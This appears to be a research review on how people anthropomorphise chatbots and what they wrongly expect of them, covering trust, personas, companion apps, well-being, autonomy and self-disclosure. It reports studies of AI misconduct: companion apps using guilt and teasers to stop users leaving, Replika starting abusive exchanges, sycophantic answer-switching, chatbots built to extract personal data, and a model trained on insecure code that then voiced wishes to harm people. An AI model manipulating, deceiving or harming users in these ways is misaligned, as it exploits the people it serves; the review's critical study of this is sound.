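Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately delegating a task, as one does with a calculator. But the experiment observed answers, and a person who was convinced by the chatbot's explanation after thinking about it would have given the same answer as one who copied it. Some participants would also have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway, because those were the tempting ones, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 80%.

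The same figures also show why people might rely on such a chatbot. If it is right with probability `q`, and people use it in the same way whatever `q` is, they will get `31.5 + 39.5q` per cent of the problems right. This exceeds 45.8% when `q` is above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy to about 51%.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. They did worse overall, but were not reliably better or worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Since they got both the rewards and the feedback, we can't tell which helped. Attentive participants must have learned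 from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable, yet the group still adopted more than half of its wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave believe that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where they work. Seven trick questions cannot establish that broad a claim. The experiments also do not show whether human-likeness causes surrender, because Shaw and Nave varied the chatbot's accuracy but not its manner. People might defer just as readily to an impersonal box that displayed the answer. To find out, researchers could combine these right and wrong answers with a human-like cue, such as the synthetic voice that Cohn and colleagues gave to half of their simulated chatbots.

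### Personality tests for chatbots

Users may also judge a chatbot by its apparent character. A person who describes himself as careful, and whose answers to a personality questionnaire support this, probably takes fewer risks than average. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. They gave 12 models two questionnaires written for people, one on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and one on self-control. They then measured how the models behaved in tasks adapted from psychology.

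In one task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned rewards and bad cards brought penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then received the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to match the user's counted as sycophancy, which is associated with agreeableness in people.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, was an exception at 82%. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 68% and 64%, but these results were uncertain enough that chance could explain both.

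Persona prompts widened the gap between a model's self-description and its behaviour. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score on the questionnaire but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy. A prompt for self-control also raised the self-control score without reliably changing how many cards the model turned over.

The questionnaires may have had little chance of predicting behaviour. Han and colleagues looked for associations across repeated runs of each model with different settings, but post-training makes a model's answers more uniform from run to run, which leaves less variation to compare with behaviour. They also did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Still, a user who wants to know whether a chatbot will stick to a correct answer under pressure would do better to contradict it than to ask whether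 it is easily swayed.

### Does an expert persona make an expert?

A chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor implies that it has medical expertise. The prompt that assigns this persona adds no medical facts to the model, but it might help the model use what it learned in training. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with and without expert personas on 21,575 questions across 27 tasks, from school algebra to law.

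Expert personas improved the score or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters improved most often, on 37% of tasks, when given a persona matched to the field of each question, such as "expert in ancient history". As a narrow specialist, Google's Gemma 2 did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Making a persona one level more specialised, say from history to ancient history, raised the score by 0.8 percentage points on average, and adding one level of education raised it by 0.7.

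Irrelevant details sometimes had a larger effect. When the researchers told models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Their measure uses the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task, which exaggerates the typical harm, but a separate analysis that averaged over personas also found a significant drop. Asking models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest models.

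Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may inflate users' trust, though they did not test this on users. Their multiple-choice and mathematics questions are also very different from a conversation with a worried parent. Still, their results show that an expert title is poor evidence of a chatbot's skill. A company that turns a general chatbot into "Dr. Moreno" has probably changed its manner much more than its medical knowledge.

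### When human terms predict well

Treating a chatbot like a person has led to mistakes, but it often works. As Freire and colleagues explain, Dennett argued that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, a strategy he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win, and will usually be right. A printout of the code would be of no use during the game. Knowing how a chatbot works is also little help in predicting it in practice, because nobody can work out by hand which word a network with billions of parameters will make most probable.

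*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic, gives a reason why human terms should suit chatbots in particular. To predict the next word in novels and forum discussions, a model has to learn how different kinds of people talk and act. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which the essay calls the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's replies are lines that the network writes for this character. It makes as much sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant as to a character in a story, though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

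This implies that training a model to give a certain reply should make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would reply that way. In experiments that the essay cites, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. A person who secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious, but one who writes it on request is only following instructions. Someone who thought of the model as matching patterns of code would have had no obvious reason to expect either result.

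The evidence is suggestive but mostly retrospective. A theory that explains surprising results after researchers have found them could perhaps also have explained the opposite results. Marks and colleagues write that they don't know how complete their account is, and in particular whether the network might have aims of its own behind the character. The essay also seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that persona prompts hardly changed behaviour. Both results could be right, though, because training on examples of misconduct alters the network itself, while adding adjectives to a prompt does not.

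The idea of a character also helps explain why expert personas disappoint. A novelist who cannot operate can still write a brilliant surgeon, because a character can have any manner the author can imagine but no more real knowledge than the author has. Human terms may therefore be more useful for predicting a chatbot's tone and apparent motives than for predicting whether its answers are correct.

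### Expecting too little

Users can also underrate a chatbot by judging it as a person. If the employer from the bookkeeping example sees an applicant get a routine entry wrong, the same arithmetic gives her only a 13% chance of solving a difficult tax problem, and he would be right not to hire her. But if he dismisses the chatbot for the same mistake, he gives up a tool that solves 80% of such problems. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones did, which suggests that such underrating could be common.

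In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* gives the examples of learners who ignore useful feedback from a language app and people who refuse AI-assisted medical triage. How often such refusals leave people worse off depends on how good the system is. Relying on old experience is particularly risky because today's leading models are far more capable than those in the studies above. A user who tried a chatbot in 2023, saw it make a silly mistake and never went back may now misjudge chatbots as badly as someone who believes everything they write.

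### A test for unrealistic expectations

An expectation about a chatbot's knowledge or reliability is unrealistic if it fails to predict what the system does. Expecting a chatbot to act like a person can therefore be realistic, as when a vegetarian expects ChatGPT to remember her diet. But someone who trusts a chatbot about a drug dose because it calls itself a doctor is relying on a poor predictor of accuracy, even if the dose turns out to be correct.

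Good predictions do not settle whether a chatbot has a mind, which *Three frameworks for AI mentality* treats as a major open question for cognitive science. The test is also harder to apply to expectations of care or loyalty, which concern motives as well as answers. But for factual work, a user can run it without any theory of minds if the trial uses the same kind of task as the real work. The employer should check the chatbot on routine entries, and on more of them than he would give an applicant, because he cannot use what he knows about people to judge the entries he hasn't checked. Twenty correct entries in a row do not rule out a high error rate, since a chatbot that gets 14% of entries wrong would still get twenty in a row right about one time in twenty.

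## What do users wrongly expect of a chatbot as a friend or carer?

Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a chatbot cares about its user, but much of what people want from a friend is conduct, which is easier to judge. They expect a friend to confide in them in return, take their side, still be there next month and act if they are in danger. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI each have millions of active users. These products can fail to meet all of these expectations, whether or not they have feelings.

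### What a friend would do

*Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance* (Maeda and Stark, 2025) examines how chatbots come to seem like social partners. Freire and colleagues summarise its account as four features. Users feel that the chatbot knows or remembers them ("illusory rapport"), and they assume that the company monitors conversations more closely than it may do ("illusory oversight"). The chatbot also sounds sure of itself ("performative confidence") and displays concern ("simulated empathy"). The account is conceptual, and experiments have not established that these features make people dependent.

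Illusory rapport makes a user's relationship with a chatbot look reciprocal. Friends who trade secrets could each hurt the other, so both have a reason to be careful. A chatbot can produce a secret on request, but it has no past to reveal and nothing to lose. *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (Maeda and Quan-Haase, 2024) borrows the term "parasocial", which describes one-sided bonds such as a viewer's affection for a television presenter. The one-sidedness is much easier to overlook with a chatbot because, unlike the presenter, it replies within seconds and can bring up the user's job interview from last week.

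Most people also assume that a friend has no financial interest in how long they talk. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) explain in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, accuse the industry of exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity. The user's interests and the company's may still coincide for years, but if they diverge, the company can put its own first because it writes the chatbot's system prompt.

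Users also can't be sure that a companion chatbot will stay the same. Its character depends on a neural network, a system prompt and stored notes, and its maker can change any of them overnight. When Replika's maker removed the app's erotic roleplay feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. These users had come to rely on a character that the company controlled, whether or not they had mistaken the chatbot for a person.

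People may want continuity even from much simpler products. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes and were more satisfied when it kept a steady style than when it adjusted its style to theirs at every turn.

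Simulated empathy can lead users to expect help in a crisis. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small percentage of users of companion chatbots disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations shared by users. The chatbot sometimes started harmful exchanges, including verbal abuse, and sometimes went along with harmful behaviour the user had brought up. People probably share their most striking conversations, so the excerpts can't show how often this happens. A friend who hears something alarming can also visit or call a relative, but any follow-up to a chatbot's reply depends on what the company has built.

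Some users may assume that an employee would step in, and they have little way of checking. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, analysed 464,687 messages from Character.AI users, but even they had no access to the platform's internal moderation rules. The assumption also conflicts with one reason people confide in a chatbot, the belief that nobody is listening.

### Deaths and lawsuits

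Some users of companion chatbots have died by suicide, and the companies have faced legal disputes. In the best-known case, plaintiffs blamed a Florida teenager's death on his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* treats the case as proof that such conversations can cause harm. Character.AI has since settled cases, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), but a settlement ends a lawsuit without a court deciding whether the chatbot caused the death.

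Maeda and Stark analysed documented cases of severe harm, including suicide, and concluded that current remedies don't account for the many contributors to a chatbot's apparent personality. They would spread governance across all of these contributors, including developers, designers, users and the institutions around them. Their account accurately describes how a companion chatbot is created, especially on a platform where users write the characters. But spreading governance this way could make blame harder to assign, even though only the company can change the product for everyone.

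### Goodbyes that discourage leaving

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot, which they wouldn't do with a spreadsheet. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, which gives a company an opportunity to intervene.

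De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps to see how they responded when a user said goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. The companions used one of six manipulative tactics in 37% of 1,200 farewells. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had taken that day. The researchers call the goodbyes "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. The rate might differ for somebody who has talked to the same companion for a year, since every goodbye in the audit came after four exchanges.

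The researchers tested the tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, counting even replies such as "I said I have to go". People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so this large increase need not mean a long delay. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

The experiments show that these messages can make people stay longer, but not that anthropomorphism is the reason. A guilt appeal makes little sense unless the user treats the companion as someone who could feel hurt. But "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" is more like a teaser headline, and could work even on someone who thinks of the chatbot as a text generator.

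Flourish used none of the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because Flourish focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons at the time. Freire and colleagues infer that manipulative farewells are a design choice. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them, but not that the other companies planned them. A model trained on romantic fiction might write "Please don't leave" without any instruction to keep the user online, though a company that knows about such replies and leaves them in place has still made a choice.

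Tactics that keep people chatting may be bad for business. In the final experiment, they also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. Coercive or needy messages provoked the strongest negative reactions.

### Are companion users worse off?

Character.AI users who seek companionship report lower well-being than other users. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used the platform for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The link to lower well-being held whether the researchers identified companionship from people's main reason, their descriptions or their chats. In the survey data, heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being.

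Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between companionship users and others was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively or were more willing to disclose personal matters. However, adding up the coefficients from the models based on people's main reason for using chatbots suggests that heavy companionship users were not the unhappiest of all.

| Change in well-being with one standard deviation more of... | Companionship users | Other users |
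|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| Willingness to disclose | −0.30 | +0.08 |

By these estimates, heavy companionship users were about as happy as light ones. The well-being gap between companionship users and other users widened with heavier use because, among the others, heavy users had higher well-being than light ones. Companionship users who disclosed more did have lower well-being, perhaps because unhappy people have more distress to disclose. The researchers also suspect that confiding helps less when the listener cannot confide in return (Stanford University, 2026). When they identified companionship from people's descriptions, the gap did not widen significantly with heavier use or greater disclosure.

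People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this companionship made up for having so few. They also found that having a large social network was less strongly linked to well-being among heavy users, and took this as a sign that chatbots may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the result is equally consistent with chatbots helping isolated people, because heavy use was more strongly linked to well-being among people with small networks (0.36 at one standard deviation below the average size) than among people with large ones (0.14 at one standard deviation above).

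A survey at one point in time can't show whether companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people look for companions. The donated chats are also a selective sample. According to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, people with lower well-being and a greater willingness to disclose were more likely to donate, and donors chose which chats to share. The researchers adjusted for some differences between donors and non-donors, but not for the choice of chats.

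Following people over time at least shows which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, which may then have made them lonelier. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes similarly mixed results from a quasi-experiment, a comparison without random assignment, and reports that the effects depend heavily on context. Something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

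Random assignment deals with that problem. In Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Some participants may have benefited and others suffered, leaving an average near zero. Participants with a stronger desire to connect tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, as the three-factor theory predicts, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that anthropomorphism is the mechanism, but they did not randomly assign people to anthropomorphise, so this evidence is correlational.

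Talking to a companion chatbot can also relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard, according to earlier work that De Freitas and colleagues cite from their own research. That work included 314 people who talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. Users who feel less lonely after a week could still be harmed over a year, for example if spending their evenings with a chatbot leaves them with fewer friends to call. Even three weeks is probably too short to detect such a change.

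Some products try to direct users towards other people. In a Stanford study described by Axios, autistic adults who practised conversations with a chatbot called Noora developed empathy skills that carried over to real encounters. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reminds users to contact other people as well as to take their medication. Its maker reports 50 interactions a day, but that figure doesn't measure whether users see more of their friends.

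### Do false beliefs about chatbots reduce autonomy?

A companion might wrong its users even if it never makes them unhappy. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that chatbots reduce people's autonomy, which is roughly their ability to act on their own values. As Freire and colleagues set it out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

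1. Talking to chatbots is likely to give people the false belief that chatbots have some human-like attributes.
2. False beliefs of this kind undermine autonomy.
3. Therefore, talking to chatbots is likely to undermine people's autonomy.

The first premise is empirical, while the second needs a philosophical defence. *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024), an earlier essay about chatbots that pass as human, offers two tests for whether a false belief reduces a person's autonomy. Under the intention test, it does if the person needed the truth for her choice to match her intention. For example, a traveller who boards the Cambridge train thinking it goes to Oxford does not do what she intended. Under the materiality test, which comes from the law on informed consent, it does if a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the truth into account.

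The essay cites a sales experiment in which chatbots sold as much as experienced human workers when customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, and about 80% less when they knew. Companion users usually know they are talking to a machine, so their false beliefs would have to be subtler than mistaking it for a human.

Suppose a woman stays up until 2 a.m. because her chatbot companion wrote that it would be lonely without her. If it cannot feel lonely, she has lost sleep to prevent loneliness that would not have occurred. A reasonable person would want to know this before deciding to stay up, so her belief fails both tests.

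Other false beliefs are harmless. Marchegiani notes that a passenger to Oxford loses no autonomy by wrongly thinking that her train continues to Manchester. Similarly, someone who talks to a chatbot because its jokes make him laugh gets what he came for, even if he wrongly credits it with a sense of humour. The second premise is therefore too broad unless it covers only false beliefs that guide people's choices. The first premise must then claim that chatbots are likely to produce beliefs of that sort.

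The best evidence that some users really believe a chatbot has emotions and needs comes from a study by Laestadius and colleagues, as described by Freire and colleagues. The study analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit community for Replika users. Some users felt obliged to attend to the chatbot's emotions and needs, and occasionally put those needs before their own. Making such sacrifices suggests real belief in a way that replying politely does not. The study shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, because these users had chosen to write about mental health on a public forum.

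Many users seem not to believe that chatbots have human qualities. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that participants formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. Neuroscience News describes a study which concluded that users treat a chatbot as a fictional character, so erasing its memory troubles them no more than closing a book. This is hard to reconcile with users' grief over changes to Replika, unless readers can also grieve when somebody rewrites a book. US adults surveyed by Colombatto and colleagues also thought ChatGPT had very little capacity for feeling.

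Marchegiani's argument does not apply to people who know what a companion chatbot is and value it anyway, because their choice is informed, though perhaps unusual. But someone who denies in an interview that a chatbot has feelings might still act as if it did while using it, and interviews are a poor way to detect this.

Relief from loneliness is a weaker objection. A patient who feels better after taking a sugar pill has still been misled if the doctor called it medicine, and a companion chatbot could likewise improve someone's mood while reducing her autonomy. Both effects may have the same cause if people feel heard because they half believe someone is listening. An experiment could test this by reminding some lonely users before every conversation that nobody is there. If they felt as much relief as users who got no reminder, the comfort would not depend on a false belief.

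The argument does not address a problem raised by manipulative farewells. A person who stays out of curiosity or irritation may have no false belief about the chatbot, yet the message has interfered with her decision to leave. Users can also make mistakes that matter about things other than the chatbot's mind. A user who is certain that Replika feels nothing may still expect its character to stay the same after the next update, or expect an employee to notice if he writes that he is in danger. If he relies on either expectation and it is false, he fails Marchegiani's tests as clearly as the woman who stayed up until two.

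## Do people tell more to a chatbot that seems human?

A man who drinks too much may tell a chatbot about it before he tells his doctor. He may do so because the chatbot replies warmly and seems to understand him, or because he likes that it is a machine and can't think less of him. Both explanations predict a good deal of self-disclosure, which means telling others personal information about oneself. But making the chatbot seem more human should increase self-disclosure under the first explanation and reduce it under the second.

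### Rapport or the absence of a judge

According to the rapport hypothesis, people open up to chatbots for the same reasons they open up to each other. *Better Data from AI Users* bases this idea on social penetration theory, in which two people become close by taking turns revealing things about themselves, first trivial and then intimate, with each disclosure prompting another. A chatbot that mentions its own nerves or childhood could start the same exchange, and trust and a feeling of closeness would lead the user to reveal even more.

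The non-judgement hypothesis, associated with a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues, is that people disclose more to a machine because nobody is there to disapprove. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer were less afraid to disclose and tried less hard to manage the impression they gave.

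Researchers can test the hypotheses against each other in two ways. The first is to tell everyone that the listener is a machine and vary how human it seems. The rapport hypothesis predicts that people will disclose more to the human-like version, while the non-judgement hypothesis predicts that they will disclose no more, and perhaps less. The second is to keep the listener's words the same and vary whether people think a person or a machine wrote them. The non-judgement hypothesis then predicts more disclosure to the supposed machine, at least about embarrassing matters.

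Both could be partly right, because the man might enjoy a warm reply from a chatbot that will never meet his wife. They conflict only if human-like cues make him feel that someone is there to judge him.

### When a chatbot talks about itself

Several experiments support the idea that people reciprocate disclosure. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites Moon (2000) and Lee and colleagues (2020), who found that users disclosed more after a computer or chatbot had disclosed something. But the reported benefits depended on whether the disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate, and *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* mentions a chatbot whose deep disclosures failed to create intimacy. Other human-like features can reduce disclosure. In a counselling experiment described in *From robots to chatbots*, users told a chatbot less when its interface included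 a visual cue, especially if the chatbot had an introverted personality.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested reciprocity with students in Germany. Participants answered eight questions and, after each answer, read their partner's answer to the same question. Real students had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and Google's PaLM 2 model, playing invented students, had written the others. In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human.

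Among the 164 who got emotional questions, those with an AI-written partner felt closer to their partner (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). They also scored slightly higher on self-disclosure, which software measured as the share of words in their answers about the self, emotions and social life.

| | Human-written partner | AI-written partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's self-disclosure | 32.3 | 38.0 |
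| Participant's self-disclosure | 33.3 | 34.8 |

Kleinert and colleagues infer that the model's openness encouraged participants to open up in return. The evidence is weak, because the difference between participants only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and the AI-written answers may have differed from the human ones in other ways. Counting words is also a crude measure of disclosure, since "My friend made me happy" would score high while "The biopsy found cancer" would probably score nothing. And because these participants thought they were writing to a fellow student, the result may not apply to people who know they are writing to a chatbot and that it has no personal experiences to share.

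### The same words from a person and a machine

In a second study, Kleinert and colleagues told another 170 participants that their partner was an AI, regardless of who or what had written the partner's answers. These participants felt less close to their partner than those who believed it was human (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote shorter answers. The shorter answers may count against the idea that people open up more when no human is judging them. But a short answer can be frank, and the questions were designed to turn strangers into friends, not to draw out shameful admissions.

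Alsaad and colleagues chose a more sensitive subject. Their 373 participants imagined a mental health consultation that ended with them being asked whether they ever saw or heard things that others don't. One group imagined a doctor in the room. The other two groups saw the conversation on a phone screen, one with a human doctor and the other with a chatbot called MindGuideBot. The wording was identical in all three cases.

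| | Feeling uninhibited | Willingness to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Doctor, by text | 4.52 | 4.23 |
| Chatbot | 4.44 | 3.85 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how uninhibited they felt, so this result did not support the non-judgement hypothesis. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose sensitive health information to chatbots than to humans, but their data support this only when the human is a doctor in the room. The two text groups, which differed only in who the listener was, did not differ significantly in willingness to disclose (p = 0.15).

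Even that comparison may not have tested the hypothesis, because many participants in both groups may have thought they were talking to a bot. Participants who saw the name "Dr. Johnny Doe" and a human doctor's icon still tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine, averaging 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group.

### Intentions and behaviour

Participants in that experiment only rated how willing they would be to disclose information, without actually disclosing any. The study by Kronemann and colleagues that linked personalisation to disclosure had the same limitation. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) varied how human-like a chatbot was and observed what 222 people told it. A human-like design could make the chatbot feel socially closer, but it could also trigger the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about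 something almost human.

Trust did not necessarily lead to disclosure, although earlier research on intentions had treated it as an important link. Privacy concerns reduced disclosure, but less when the information was highly sensitive, perhaps because people with a serious problem need help badly enough to take the risk. Zhang and Zhu conclude that the mechanisms behind actual sharing differ from those behind the intention to share, so questionnaires about willingness to share are weak evidence for either hypothesis.

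Familiarity doesn't reliably help either. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a stranger who would forget the conversation with one that introduced itself as a lasting companion who would remember it. The companion did not consistently encourage disclosure over two sessions. Participants felt more at ease discussing emotions with it if the first session had been about facts, as social penetration theory predicts. The experiment mainly measured how participants felt about disclosing, so it doesn't show how much more they would have revealed.

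### Asking bluntly and asking kindly

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots instructed to collect personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, they randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each combining one of three language models with one of four styles. The ordinary version had no instructions to collect anything. The direct version asked openly for personal details, and the helpful version was supposed to answer the user's question before asking. The supportive version also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

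Software counted the personal details in each conversation. The most common were age, hobbies and country. The researchers compared some participants' statements with the recruitment platform's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details.

| Style | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest | Low | 7.5% |
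| Supportive | More | Low | 10% |
| Helpful | Most | Higher | 42.5% |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 40% |

The direct and helpful versions did not differ significantly in how many details they collected. Zhan and colleagues call the supportive style the most effective, but it collected significantly fewer details than the other two, although all three asked about equally often. Adding sympathy to the helpful style therefore reduced the total, which the rapport hypothesis would not predict. The case for the supportive style is stronger if accuracy matters, because its users were much less likely to say they had made things up. The totals include invented details, so we can't tell which style obtained the most true information.

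The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and the others is weak evidence about the effect of human-likeness, because in most conversations the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details, and people are more likely to state their age when asked. One participant told the direct chatbot only roughly where they lived and refused to name a city or region. Another said of it, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

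The supportive style also tests both hypotheses at once. Its sympathy and stories should build rapport, while its non-judgemental manner should remove the fear of disapproval. Its assurances of confidentiality could have made disclosure seem less risky without either effect. A few participants found the stories inauthentic, and one objected to a personal question by replying, "You're just an AI."

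Zhan and colleagues also tried a web form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of those who saw the form disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three information-seeking chatbots. A form can't judge people either, so not being judged isn't enough to make them disclose. But the form appeared before the conversation, when people had no particular reason to fill it in, whereas a chatbot can ask about work once the user mentions a job search.

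### What users give as their reasons

People may confide in a chatbot because it is useful, whether or not it seems human. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, interviewed 21 US users who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Almost all said they disclosed more when they perceived it. Yet most also thought that a chatbot could not feel what they felt or genuinely care about them.

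Participants valued chatbots that understood their situation in depth, remembered what they had said, took their feelings seriously and gave practical advice. One participant, whose father had died, talked to a chatbot about grief and appreciated that it referred to earlier conversations. Such empathy can encourage people to confide in a chatbot even if they don't believe it feels anything. But a few participants felt manipulated when a chatbot responded sympathetically to complaints about its mistakes without correcting them.

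Users also reacted to artificiality in opposite ways. One said they could tell ChatGPT more because they would not feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. Another said they would be less open about their trauma if a chatbot seemed fake or robotic. If such differences are common, a human-like cue could strongly affect many people in opposite directions but have little average effect, which may be one reason the experiments disagree.

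In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed another 21 US adults, who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. One felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because "it's not gonna judge me", which fits the non-judgement hypothesis. But about half described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach, and some had few friends, so these people may have had nobody else to tell.

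Disclosure may also bring relief whether the listener is a person or a chatbot. In a study of 98 people by Ho and colleagues, described in *Replika in the Metaverse*, those who disclosed to a chatbot gained as many emotional benefits as those who disclosed to a person. Interviews suggest that neither hypothesis covers all of these reasons, but they can't establish how much each reason matters, because people often don't know why they said something.

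### Personal details in real conversations

People share a lot of personal information with chatbots outside the laboratory. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information, defined broadly using 20 categories, in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. The median user revealed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

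Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, found a much lower rate, with private details in 8% of 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared through public links. The two figures aren't comparable, because one is a share of messages and the other a share of whole conversations, and people are presumably less likely to publish their most intimate chats.

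Of the conversations with private details, 49% contained identifiers, 40% locations and 3% health information. These details seem to come more from practical tasks, such as pasting in a CV or planning a delivery, than from people confiding in the chatbot. However, the categories left out religion, sexual orientation and political opinions, which are hard to detect reliably, so the study would have missed some of the most personal disclosures.

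Long conversations were 2.5 times as likely as short ones to contain private details, but people may not have become less careful, since a longer text has more room for a name or address. The timing is more telling, as 60% of the disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may gradually lose awareness of privacy. Growing rapport could produce the same pattern, but so could someone who spends an hour improving a cover letter and adds their phone number at the end.

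The task itself often calls for personal information. Zhang et al. (2023) give a fictional example inspired by real use, in which a user asks ChatGPT about a diagnosis and supplies medical codes and a doctor's email address when the chatbot asks for them. *Trust No Bot*, a study of real ChatGPT conversations, looked for sensitive topics as well as identifying details. Zhan and colleagues report that it found people often discussed their health, relationships and preferences.

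None of these studies compared a more human-like chatbot with a less human-like one, so they show how much people disclose but not whether human-likeness makes them disclose more. They also can't be used to tell true details from invented ones. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues included false names and ages, so not every detail in a chat log should be taken as a fact about the person who wrote it.

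### A confidant that belongs to a company

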